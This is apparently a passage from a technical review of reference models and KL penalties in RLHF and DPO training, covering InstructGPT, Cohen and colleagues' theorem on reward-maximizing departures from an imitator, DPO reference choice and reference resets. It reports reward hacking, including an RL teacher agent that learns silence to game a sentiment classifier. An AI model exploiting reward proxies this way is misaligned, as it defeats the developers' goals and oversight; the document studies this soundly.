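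The pretraining term applies directly to web documents, including kinds of text that customers rarely ask about. As a BC term, it also penalizes the policy for giving low probability to text in the data. Both differences make web text the better choice for keeping broad abilities. But web text doesn't contain what the contractors taught, so training on it can't keep responses to customers close to the demonstrations or the reward model's data.

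Adding pretraining text also lowered scores on TruthfulQA. At 1.3 billion parameters, RL raised the share of true and informative answers from 19% to 52%, but the added text reduced it to 29%. The largest model lost only about six points. Ouyang and colleagues don't explain the drop, but it may be because web text repeats many of the misconceptions that the test covers.

Some of InstructGPT's faults probably didn't come from either anchor. It hedged too much on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect the reward model contributed to this because they had told labelers to reward humility. A different anchor would not correct that preference.

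### The penalty opposes improvements too

A KL penalty applies to harmful and beneficial changes alike. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of change by fine-tuning four models, already trained to follow instructions, on mathematics or code. They tested 15 kinds of behavior before and after, including refusing harmful requests, telling the truth, flattering the user and accepting shutdown. Plain supervised fine-tuning moved the scores by an average of 5 points. Of the 60 scores, 15 for each model, 28 improved and 30 got worse.

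For two of the models, each with about 3 billion parameters, they then added a KL penalty toward the model before fine-tuning, applied during supervised training rather than RLHF. The table covers 112 more detailed scores. Its last two columns count the scores that a statistical test could classify as having moved or as having stayed within 5 points of their starting values.

| β | Average change, in points | Moved | Stayed |
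|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 |

The strongest penalty halved the average change, shrinking beneficial changes as well as harmful ones. Anchoring to an SFT model therefore protects its good behaviors but also slows the correction of its bad ones.

Elcock and colleagues found that a penalty on mathematics and coding prompts limited changes on unrelated tests, whereas the penalty in InstructGPT did not limit changes on reading tests. The choice of reference may explain the difference. Elcock and colleagues used the network that training started from, so a strong penalty mostly made the weights move less. In the InstructGPT experiment with GPT-3 as the reference, RL started from a different network. Elcock's models may also have drifted less partly because they learned less of the new task.

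### When the reference only predicts a trusted person

The optimum of a KL-penalized objective has the form of Bayes' rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference as the prior, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) adds that exp(r/β) acts as the likelihood. On this view, the trained policy can only learn behavior to which the prior gives some probability. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that a reference trained to predict a trusted person gives some probability to many things the person would never do.

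Let τ be the trusted person's policy. Imitation makes KL(τ ‖ π_ref) small, and the penalty keeps KL(π ‖ π_ref) small. The developer wants KL(π ‖ τ) to be small too, but the other two don't guarantee this. Suppose the person never takes a certain action and the reference gives it a probability of 1%. Then KL(τ ‖ π_ref) is only 0.01, but a policy that always takes the action has a KL of 4.6 from the reference and an infinite KL from the person.

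Cohen and colleagues' main theorem limits how much KL divergence such a departure can produce. It concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable policy and halves a policy's initial weight for each extra bit in its program. Given an event that has never happened before, every hypothesis about the person has a counterpart that agrees with it until the event and predicts the pursuit of maximum reward afterwards. No amount of past data can separate the two, because both predict that data equally well. If the switch takes Δ extra bits to write, the second hypothesis keeps at least 2^−Δ of the first one's weight. A policy that pursues near-maximal reward after the event therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ log 2 over the rest of its life.

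Δ grows with the length of the shortest descriptions of the event, the reward function and a number that sets how close to the maximum the policy must come. It doesn't depend on how careful the person was. More demonstrations help only by using up the simple events, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

#### How well the assumptions fit

A finite language model shares the relevant weakness to some degree, even though it does not keep every computable hypothesis. Its output layer gives every token a probability above zero, and training on demonstrations only indirectly affects the probabilities of responses that nobody wrote. Whether those probabilities shrink with complexity as the theorem requires is an empirical question.

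The reward function must also have a short description. This is reasonable in Cohen and colleagues' setting, where the agent observes its rewards and adds them up. InstructGPT's reward was the output of a network with 6 billion parameters. If its shortest description took a billion bits, the theorem would allow a KL of about 700 million, which is too large to be a useful constraint. Simple ways to exploit such a reward may still exist, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

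The argument also depends on episode length. InstructGPT's episodes ended after one response. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the switch could add up to 693 nats of KL, far more than any plausible KL budget for a single response (Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 to 10 nats in their writing tasks). Spread over an agent's next million actions, the same 693 nats is 0.0007 per action. The argument therefore applies much better to long-running agents than to the chat models for which developers adopted the SFT reference.

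The argument assumes that near-maximal reward is bad and that the agent can find a policy that earns it. The theorem proves only that such a policy exists within the KL limit.

#### A teacher that says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a base model. They trained an agent to play a teacher while Mixtral played the student, and a classifier rewarded the teacher for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Mixtral was also the reference. They set a hard limit of 10 or 20 on the total KL over a 256-token conversation, instead of a penalty.

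With a KL limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the classifier scored this as neutral, 0.5 out of 1. Nearly all of the KL came at the start, because after a few empty turns Mixtral predicted more of them. With a limit of 10, the agents also shifted toward silence, but less reliably. GPT-3.5 judged the unmodified model's teaching better than theirs 85% of the time. In longer conversations the teacher was silent at least as often, even though the KL per token was lower, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total KL.

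They also argue that fewer than one in 22,000 (e^10) real conversations would have such a teacher, so the agent must be further from the training data than from Mixtral. The rate is a guess, and the threshold applies to an agent that always falls silent. If the agent falls silent in only half its conversations, the argument requires such silence in fewer than about one in 2 billion real conversations. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test whether reward-maximizing policies are generally simple. It does show that RL can produce a simple and unhelpful habit despite a fairly tight limit on how far the agent moves from a base model.

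Both the SFT model and the base model have drawbacks as the reference. An SFT model predicts what people selected by the developer would write, but InstructGPT's was trained on demonstrations for only 13,000 prompts, so many requests would be unlike those it was trained on. A base model learns from far more text, but nobody vetted the people who wrote it.

#### A more cautious reference

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis about the person gives it. If the true description of the person is among those hypotheses, the reference never gives an action more probability than the person would. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is then at least as large as KL(π ‖ τ), so a limit on the first also limits the second. The probabilities usually sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a human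 for help. No one knows a practical way to compute this reference. A group of separately trained models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend that where a mistake could be catastrophic.

This is nearly the reverse of Rudner and colleagues' Gaussian process, which became less restrictive away from the demonstrations. Loosening the restriction there works when the reward is right and the robot can practice safely. Cohen and colleagues consider agents whose reward is wrong, and the reference most needs to constrain those agents in unfamiliar situations.

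## Replacing the reference in direct preference optimization

InstructGPT's training required a separate reward model and a round of RL. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on the human comparisons with a supervised loss. DPO still needs a reference model, and developers usually choose the SFT model that training starts from. But the reference only has to assign probabilities to responses already in the dataset, so almost any language model can serve as the reference.

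### Where the reference enters the loss

Each training example has a prompt, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer y_w with probability σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The reward r is unknown, but rearranging the formula for the tilted reference π* gives

r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards. DPO then puts the policy in training, π, in place of π* and maximizes the probability of the recorded preferences:

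L_DPO(π) = − average of log σ( β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] )

Let δ_π = log π(y_w) − log π(y_l) be the policy's log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, and δ_ref the same quantity for the reference. The loss becomes

L_DPO(π) = − average of log σ( β(δ_π − δ_ref) )

The reference therefore contributes a single number for each pair, which a developer can compute before training begins. The reference can differ from the policy in size, and even in how it splits text into tokens, because it only has to give a probability for each whole response.

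Subtracting the reward formula for y_l from the one for y_w shows what the ideal policy does with a pair:

δ_π* = δ_ref + (r(y_w) − r(y_l)) / β

With β = 0.1 and a reward gap of 0.5, which means that people prefer y_w 62% of the time, training adds 5 to the log-odds of the preferred response, multiplying its odds by e⁵, or about 148. The ideal policy therefore favors the preferred response unless the reference favors the rejected one by at least 148 to 1. If the reference favors the rejected response by 1,000 to 1, the ideal policy still favors it by about 7 to 1. Halving β to 0.05 would raise the multiplier to 22,026 and make the preferred response a 22-to-1 favorite.

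Odds of 1,000 to 1 between two whole responses are not unusual. If each response has 200 tokens, an average difference of 0.035 in log-probability per token is enough to produce those odds. Longer responses also tend to have lower probabilities because they have more tokens.

### When the reference outweighs the preference

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how often DPO overturns its reference. They trained two 7-billion-parameter SFT models, one built on Mistral 7B and the other, Tulu 2, on Llama 2, using 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset scored by GPT-4. The table shows the Mistral model with itself as the reference. The middle columns are percentages of held-out pairs. The last column is the AlpacaEval 2 score, the length-corrected rate at which GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to its own on about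 800 instructions.

| β | Odds moved toward the preferred response | Policy favors the preferred response | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 43.5 | 7.57 |
| 0.1 | 71.8 | 49.5 | 14.03 |
| 0.05 | 74.4 | 51.3 | 13.29 |
| 0.02 | 74.6 | 54.4 | 16.06 |
| 0.01 | 75.1 | 60.5 | 16.25 |
| 0.005 | 76.6 | 70.4 | 12.36 |

At β = 0.1, a common setting at the time, training shifted the odds toward the preferred response for 72% of pairs, but the policy favored that response in only half of them. A smaller β overturned more of the reference's rankings, as the formula predicts, but ranking more pairs correctly did not always lead to better answers. The best score came at 0.01, and at 0.005 the Tulu model's output broke down completely.

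In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat these pairs as a flaw in DPO's theory. They claim that DPO and RLHF optimize the same objective only if δ_ref is above −(r(y_w) − r(y_l))/β for every pair, that is, only if the RLHF optimum favors the preferred response in every pair. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, they found that 45.5% of pairs violated this condition.

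Yang and colleagues' proof doesn't establish the claim. If a share p of people prefer y_w and the labels reflect that share, the average loss for the pair is lowest where σ(β(δ_π − δ_ref)) = p. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that point is exactly the RLHF optimum, whichever response the optimum favors. If each pair instead has only one label, p is 1 and the loss keeps falling as δ_π grows, so DPO has no finite optimum, whichever response the reference favors. One half of the proof uses the first kind of label and the other half uses the second, so the difference they find comes from the labels. They note in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO holds whichever response the optimum favors.

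The 45.5% is also uncertain. Their average reward gap works out to 0.02, which under the Bradley–Terry model would mean people choose the better response only 50.5% of the time, so the gaps presumably came from a reward model whose scores aren't on that scale. If the typical gap were 2 (an 88% preference) and the reference's log-odds were roughly normal, the 45.5% would fall to about 30%.

Their point about the course of training holds up better. The gradient for each pair is proportional to a weight,

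σ( β(δ_ref − δ_π) )

which is 0.5 at the start if the policy begins as a copy of the reference. In the 1,000-to-1 example, the weight falls to 0.33 by the time the policy reaches even odds, which is still enough to learn from. But the standard deviation of δ_ref in their data was about 47. For a pair with δ_ref = −47, the weight at even odds is below 1%. The loss can therefore be close to zero while the policy still slightly favors the rejected response.

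#### Deliberately damaged references

Yang and colleagues also made the reference worse on purpose. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then used the damaged model as both starting point and reference for DPO on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same models with their own method, constrained preference optimization (CPO), which subtracts a margin m inside the σ:

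β(δ_π − δ_ref) − m = β( δ_π − (δ_ref + m/β) )

The right-hand side shows that CPO is equivalent to DPO with a reference that favors the preferred response more. As printed, m is proportional to 1/π_ref(y_w) + 1/π_ref(y_l), which would be extremely large for whole responses, so the experiments presumably used a rescaled version. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4.1.

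| Data used to damage the model | Pairs violating the condition | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.23 | 27.60 |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.48 | 27.35 |
| 40% | 60.0% | 15.98 | 24.34 |

The starting model is the same within each row, so the gains of 8 to 12 points come from changing what the reference contributes to the loss. Without the damage, the gain was much smaller. With an older judge, DPO scored 25.09 and CPO 26.57. Comparing different rows is harder because more damage also left less data for DPO.

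A simpler correction raises every negative δ_ref to zero, so that the reference never favors a rejected response. When training started from the undamaged model, this correction scored 23.86, compared with 33.97 for CPO under the same judge. The paper does not report that judge's score for ordinary DPO starting from the undamaged model, so it is unclear whether the simpler correction helped.

CPO also no longer optimizes the RLHF objective. If the reference gives a response much higher probability than an alternative that people slightly prefer, the RLHF optimum can also give that response higher probability. A developer who adds the margin is choosing to trust the label over the reference.

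### A stronger model as the reference

Liu and colleagues replaced the SFT reference with each of two stronger models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which score 20.55 and 34.40 on AlpacaEval 2. The policy still started from its own SFT model. The table gives the best score across the values of β they tried.

| Trained model | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct as reference | Llama-3-70B as reference |
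|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps only when it is compatible with the model being trained. The strongest reference was not the best one for the Mistral model, and one reference helped one model but hurt the other.

The best β also rose, from 0.01 or 0.02 when each model was its own reference to 1 when it used its better outside reference. At β = 1, a reward gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds by only 1.6, so the target odds are close to the reference's. At β = 10 the factor is 1.05, and the Mistral model still scored 18.74 with the Mistral-7B-Instruct reference, above its best score when it was its own reference.

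Yang and colleagues' analysis of large β helps explain this. As β grows, the loss divided by β approaches max(0, δ_ref − δ_π), so training raises the policy's log-odds, δ_π, only until they match the reference's, δ_ref. A policy that starts as a copy of the reference has almost nothing to learn from this loss. If the reference is a better model, the policy learns to match its log-odds on the recorded pairs, at least where the reference's are higher. In this setup, the Mistral model may have gained more from matching the reference than from being free to depart from it. Its final score of 20.25 was almost the same as the reference's 20.55.

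Liu and colleagues also tested two references with less information. One gives every response the same probability, which is equivalent to having no reference in the loss. The other is the SFT model without the prompt, so its probabilities reflect what responses generally look like but not what was asked. With these references, the Mistral model's best scores were 12.84 and 13.63, compared with 16.25 for the ordinary reference. Its answers were about twice as long with the uniform reference as with the ordinary one. A reference that is no better than the starting model can therefore still be useful, partly by keeping answers from becoming too long.

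### What "compatible" might mean

Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference should resemble the trained model, perhaps through a shared architecture or similar pretraining data. They describe the two Mistral models as descendants of the same base model, and Tulu 2 comes from an earlier generation of Llama. They offer this only as one possible explanation, based on four pairings and one benchmark.

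Only two of the pairings clearly differ from the ordinary choice. The Mistral pairing gained 4 points, and Tulu 2 with the Mistral reference failed, with output that also broke down at every β of 0.1 or below. Tulu 2 with Llama-3-70B gained 0.7 points and the Mistral model with the same reference lost 0.9, but both differences could be chance, because a score near 15% on about 800 test instructions has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points.

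The policy and reference model don't seem to need a shared tokenizer. Llama 3 and Tulu 2 use different tokenizers, yet pairing them did no harm, as one would expect from the loss.

Compatibility might instead depend on how far apart the two models' log-odds are on the training pairs. When the reference is a different model, the weights no longer start at 0.5. At β = 1, a pair for which δ_ref is 10 below δ_π starts with a weight of 0.00005 and is effectively ignored. A pair for which δ_ref is 10 above δ_π starts near full weight and stays there until δ_π has risen most of the way to δ_ref. A reference whose log-odds differ greatly from the policy's could therefore make training ignore much of the data and push hard on the rest. Liu and colleagues mention the KL divergence between the models as a possible measure but note that it is hard to estimate. Comparing δ_ref with δ_π over the training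 pairs would be much easier, but it remains to be shown that this difference predicts which references work.

Another experiment casts doubt on the importance of family resemblance between the reference and the trained model. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with each of seven references in turn. The references came from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Yi and Phi families and ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers concluded that the choice of reference made little difference. They compare the reference to a check on grammatical coherence and attribute nearly all the useful signal to the preference pairs.

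That conclusion may not apply to Liu and colleagues' setup. Wu and Echarghaoui divided each log-probability by the length of the response, which shrinks the differences between models and might make an otherwise unsuitable reference harmless. They also measured only how often the trained policy ranks held-out pairs correctly, not the quality of the answers it writes. In Liu and colleagues' β experiment, the setting with the most accurate ranking had the lowest AlpacaEval score of any trained version of the Mistral model. The two studies give little support to any particular definition of compatibility.

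### A reference that has already learned from the pairs

A developer can avoid the question of which model family the reference should come from by deriving the reference from the starting model. *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) does this in two rounds. The first round trains the SFT model on the preference data with either DPO or SimPO, which has no reference model. The second freezes the result as a "guiding" reference and trains the original SFT model with DPO on the same pairs.

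The guide changes how much weight each pair gets. Suppose one pair's log-odds rose by 10 in the first round and another's fell by 10. At β = 0.1, the second round starts with weights of 0.73 and 0.27 for these pairs, whereas ordinary DPO starts both at 0.5. Pan and colleagues argue that the guide gives more weight to pairs the model can learn and less to pairs that are too hard or conflict with the others. This resembles the weighted cloning used in offline RL, except that the weights come from an earlier training run instead of a reward.

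Pan and colleagues tested Llama3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They gave the base versions supervised training on 200,000 conversations, then trained them on UltraFeedback pairs. For the instruction-tuned versions, they sampled six responses to each prompt from the model itself, scored them with a reward model and paired the best with the worst. The second round raised the length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 by an average of 2.5 points, and the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, by 2.6.

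In theory, the guide adds little that a smaller β couldn't. If two DPO rounds use the same β and both reach their optimum, they end at the same policy as one round with the original reference and half the β, because successive tilts add up, as with the moving anchor in offline RL. Pan and colleagues also tuned β and the learning rate for the one-round methods, so a poorly chosen β is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The benefit probably comes from the path training takes, as they argue, since one pass over the data ends well before the optimum. The method requires training twice.

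*Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025) gives similar advice for a version of DPO that trains only on tokens selected with the help of the reference. It recommends either a larger reference or one of the same size already trained with DPO on the same data.

Pan and colleagues see an advantage in the same small weights that Yang and colleagues see as a defect. Both describe pairs whose rejected response the reference favors. If most of those pairs are mislabeled or beyond the model's ability, reducing their weight should help. If they contain good behavior that the model rarely shows, training will neglect exactly what the developer wanted to teach. The average gains in *Pre-DPO* suggest that the first case was more common in its data, but an average over many prompts could hide losses on rare ones. (Pan and colleagues keep the guide fixed throughout the second round,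 unlike trust-region DPO, which updates the reference during training.)

### A distilled reference

In *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, Cha and Cho (2025) focus mainly on rare good behavior. Distillation trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Developers often do this before preference training because the small model is cheaper to work with. Cha and Cho argue that distillation keeps common responses and loses rare ones, so the small model makes a poor reference. They recommend training the larger model on preferences first and then distilling it.

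The odds formula shows how much such a loss could matter. Suppose the larger model is 100 times as likely to give a common response as a rare, better one. With β = 0.1 and a reward gap of 0.5, the ideal policy is about 1.5 times as likely to give the better response as the common one. If distillation makes the better response ten times rarer relative to the common one, the ideal policy is instead about 7 times as likely to give the common response.

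Cha and Cho also argue that the DPO gradient vanishes when the reference gives the preferred response almost no probability. This isn't true at the start of training, because DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5 when the policy begins as a copy of its reference. The gradient weakens only as the policy's odds of the preferred response over the rejected one rise above the reference's. But when the training pairs come from the policy's own samples, DPO, like RL, can't reinforce responses the policy never produces.

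Cha and Cho's first experiment uses points in a plane instead of text. The true distribution has eight clusters, and the reward is highest at the center of one of them, the target. The larger model is a mixture of six Gaussians fitted to samples, and the small one is a distilled mixture of three or four. Before any preference training, the larger model produced more than twice as many samples in the highest-reward region as the three-Gaussian model. Cha and Cho tried preference training before and after distillation, running each order 20 times with DPO and with two RL algorithms, and always ended with a small model. Preference training before distillation gave higher rewards, more samples near the target and less variation between runs. With DPO, this order put more samples near the target whether the preference pairs came from fresh samples or a fixed dataset. With RL, longer training did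 not make up for distilling first.

The second experiment used SmolLM2, a family of small language models. The researchers trained a 360-million-parameter model on text sampled from the 1.7-billion-parameter version, then distilled it into a 135-million-parameter model. Preference training again worked better before distillation than after it. Over three runs with DPO, training on preferences first gave higher reward and more output resembling the target, although distilling first covered slightly more of the original distribution.

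This is weak evidence about the reference, because changing the order of the steps also gives the model that goes through preference training a different starting point and nearly three times as many parameters. Distillation was mild, with samples drawn at a temperature of 0.95. If applied to whole responses, that temperature would only lengthen the odds against a response from 1,000 to 1 to about 1,400 to 1, so the difference in size may have mattered more.

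The target is also a strange choice for a study of rare behavior. Cha and Cho made it by distilling the 360-million-parameter model at a temperature of 0.8, which concentrates the output on common sentences. The reward was therefore higher for text to which this model already assigned high probability, and preference training in the recommended order started from the same model.

DPO would allow a cleaner test. A developer could start from the 135-million-parameter model in two runs on the same pairs, using that model as the reference in one and the larger model in the other, so any difference in the results would come from the reference.

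### Several references at once

Instead of choosing one reference, a developer can penalize the KL to several, with weights α_i that sum to one. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) shows that this is exactly equivalent to a penalty toward one combined reference:

Σ α_i KL(π ‖ π_i) = KL(π ‖ π̂) − log C, with π̂(y) = Π π_i(y)^α_i / C

C makes the probabilities in π̂ sum to one and does not depend on the policy. The combined reference is a weighted geometric mean, so its log-odds for a pair are the weighted average of the individual references' log-odds, Σ α_i δ_i. An earlier method, multi-reference preference optimization (MRPO), approximates the solution with a harmonic mean.

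Both the geometric and the harmonic mean give little weight to responses that only some of the references make likely. If two equally weighted references give a response probabilities of 10% and 0.1%, the geometric mean is 1% and the harmonic mean about 0.2%, before rescaling. If any reference gives a response zero probability, so do both means. Keeping what each model does well would require an ordinary average of their probabilities, which here is about 5%. That corresponds to the mixed dataset with one skilled writer in the first section.

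Wu and Echarghaoui tested MRPO with all seven of their references, along with a variant that averages the DPO losses instead of the references. They trained on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or from SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests. The original method weights each reference by how strongly it distinguishes the two responses in each training pair. They considered this weighting prone to overfitting and tried other schemes, such as weighting references by their accuracy on separate validation pairs. The other schemes improved on the original weights on SafeRLHF. On UltraFeedback, the original method failed numerically within five batches.

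Ordinary DPO with a single reference still did better in nearly every comparison. On SafeRLHF, six of the seven references each beat every combination when used alone. On UltraFeedback, only the averaged loss with accuracy-based weights beat the single references, and its lead was small compared with the error bars. Wu and Echarghaoui suggest that the separate KL terms pull the gradient in conflicting directions. They did not test the exact geometric mean, which would remove the approximation but not the differences between the references.

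## Moving the reference during preference training

A fixed reference keeps pulling the policy back toward its starting point, including the faults it started with, even after the policy has improved. In 2023 and 2024, researchers who trained language models on preferences began to update the policy or the reference at intervals instead. In theory, resetting the reference has the same effect as using a weaker penalty, but some experiments have found a difference.

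### Three early methods

The earliest of the three, *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (2023), resets the policy and leaves the training objective alone. Alongside the policy's weights θ, the trainer keeps a running average,

θ_avg ← η θ_avg + (1 − η) θ

with η slightly below 1. At regular intervals, the average replaces the policy, and the average itself goes back to the initial model. Each average therefore starts out as the initial model and still contains some of it at the next reset. With η = 0.99 and 100 steps between resets, for example, the initial weights make up 37% of the average, so a reset takes the policy part of the way back to where it began. The paper reports higher reward with less drift from the original model's behavior on a small translation benchmark. The method also did better than every alternative tested on a film-review sentiment task, and it improved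 a technical chatbot built on LLaMA-7B.

Trust-region DPO moves the reference toward the policy. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, proposed two versions. The hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. The soft update mixes their weights after every step:

θ_ref ← α θ + (1 − α) θ_ref

Their reason concerns how DPO training proceeds. DPO is meant to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, but in practice both probabilities often fall, and the lost probability goes to responses outside the dataset. Meanwhile, the weight on each pair, σ(β(δ_ref − δ_π)), shrinks as the policy's log-odds δ_π rise above the reference's. The curvature of the loss also shrinks, and Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that a bad start then becomes hard to reverse. A hard update sets δ_ref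 equal to δ_π, which returns every weight to 0.5. In a toy problem, ordinary DPO moved probability to sequences outside the data, while both kinds of update reduced the probability of those sequences.

Updating the reference during DPO training improved the win rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model by 8.4% on Reddit summaries judged by GPT-4. The gains were 14.3% with IPO and 15% with KTO, two related losses. In tests of general assistance, Llama 3 8B gained 9.5 points with DPO, 15.1 with IPO and 2.3 with KTO. Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared models at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, and those trained with a moving reference got better ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They conclude that moving away from the SFT model is not harmful in itself.

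On a smaller Pythia model, the soft update worked best with α between 0.5 and 0.6, where the reference barely anchors the policy. At α = 0.6, the reference trails the policy by an average of two thirds of a training step. The weight on each pair stays close to 0.5, so the loss keeps pushing up every pair's log-odds at nearly constant strength until training ends. The best hard update, with τ = 512, does restrain the policy between resets.

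WARP (2024), by Ramé and colleagues, brought the moving average into RL by using it as the reference in the KL penalty. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, use the same average but compute the penalty token by token, whereas WARP's penalty covers the whole response. They also analyze how the gap between the policy and its average develops when the reward gradient stays constant. A policy with a fixed reference would stop where the two forces balance. With a moving average, their equations imply that the policy keeps going at a constant speed, which is a fraction

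(1 − η) / (1 − η + c)

of its speed without a penalty. Here c is the learning rate times β times λ, and λ measures how strongly a change of weights in that direction alters the model's output. At η = 0.99, the policy moves at a tenth of full speed in a direction with c = 0.09 and at 91% of full speed in one with c = 0.001. The moving average therefore slows changes that strongly affect the output, but it sets no limit on how far they can go. (If c exceeds 1 + η in any direction, the gap between the policy and the average oscillates and grows.)

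Zhang and Ba raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 50.8% to 53.9%. The gain comes from combining the moving average with a new way of estimating the KL.

### Repeated resets and a weaker penalty

Suppose RL reaches the exact optimum before each reset. Let π_0 be the initial policy and reference, and let π_k be the policy after k rounds. The first round gives the tilted reference:

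π_1(y) = π_0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z_1

The second round uses π_1 as its reference and tilts it by the same factor:

π_2(y) = π_1(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z_2 = π_0(y) exp(2r(y)/β) / (Z_1 Z_2)

Each further round adds r/β to the exponent, so

π_k(y) ∝ π_0(y) exp(k r(y)/β) = π_0(y) exp( r(y) / (β/k) )

This is the optimum of a single round with the original reference and a penalty of β/k. (In the iterative refinement of offline RL, the critic changes between rounds, so the exponent sums different Q-values.) Anchor B from the first section gives the best response one time in ten. One round at β = 1 with an accurate reward raises its average reward to 0.42. Ten rounds raise it to 0.98, the same as one round at β = 0.1.

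A developer could therefore, in principle, skip the resets and divide β by the number of rounds. If resets do better than that, the benefit must come from something the formula leaves out. For example, real training takes a limited number of gradient steps and doesn't reach the optimum. Quite different weights can also produce similar proxy rewards, and the training path may determine which weights result.

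### Summaries judged by a stronger reward model

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tested resetting the reference against keeping it fixed, using Reddit summaries. Noukhovitch had earlier worked on Elastic Reset, but the team took the idea of resetting the reference from ProRL, a recipe for training reasoning models.

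They replaced human judgment with a "gold" reward model of 8 billion parameters, which labeled about 278,000 pairs of summaries from each SFT model. They then trained a proxy reward model, built from that SFT model, on these labels. RL used only the proxy's scores, so they could use the gold model to check whether a higher proxy reward meant better summaries. The RL algorithm was a variant of GRPO, which compares each response with the average of several responses to the same prompt. They reset the reference every 200 steps.

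The table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold model preferred to the dataset's reference summaries.

| Model | SFT only | DPO | DPO with hard updates | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

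Resets added about 16 points for the two smallest models and 8 for Pythia 2.8B. Pythia 1B with resets did better than Pythia 2.8B with a fixed reference. Qwen 1.5B gained nothing. It had already reached 82.5% with a fixed reference, so perhaps its proxy reward left less to exploit, but Ackermann and colleagues don't test this. The table has no error margins, but chance is unlikely to explain 16-point differences in two model families.

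In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, trust-region DPO scored less than two points above or below DPO, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues found gains on the same kind of task. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that resets help by keeping the policy away from errors in a reward model, and DPO has no reward model. The two studies also used different judges, and Gorbatovski and colleagues' 8.4% gain came from a larger model.

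#### Tests of the weaker-penalty explanation

For Pythia 1B, no fixed β that Ackermann and colleagues tried matched resetting the reference. They claim this for "all possible weights", but they list only six values, from 0.03 to 0.08.

A closer test compares a run at β = 0.06 with a fixed reference to a run at β = 0.3 with resets. By the formula, the two have the same optimum after five rounds. The comparison was made at step 1,200, when the second run had completed six rounds, equivalent to β = 0.05, so the match is only approximate. Their proxy rewards were similar at that step, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. If both runs had reached their exact optima, their gold rewards would have been about the same too.

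Loosening the penalty gradually explains part of the difference. Ackermann and colleagues kept the initial model as the reference and used β/i in round i, so each round had the same ideal policy as it would with resets. This schedule did notably better than a constant β but still fell short of resets. They attribute the remaining gap to the reset reference keeping the policy near the good region found in the previous round, which a weak penalty toward a distant original model doesn't do.

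### Flat optima and accurate rewards

Ackermann and colleagues' main explanation concerns the kind of optimum that training reaches. An optimum is flat if small changes to the policy's weights barely reduce the reward, and sharp if they reduce it a lot. They argue that reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in its proxy reward, often means reaching a sharp optimum of the proxy. For instance, a judge might give a wrong answer a high score only when it has some peculiar formatting.

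The argument links flatness to accuracy in three steps. Training that keeps the gradient small tends to find flat optima. At a flat optimum, similar responses get similar proxy rewards. And if the true reward changes smoothly from one response to the next, then two nearly identical responses with very different proxy rewards reveal an error in the proxy. The paper turns the last step into a bound on the reward model's extra loss in predicting preferences, compared with a perfect reward model:

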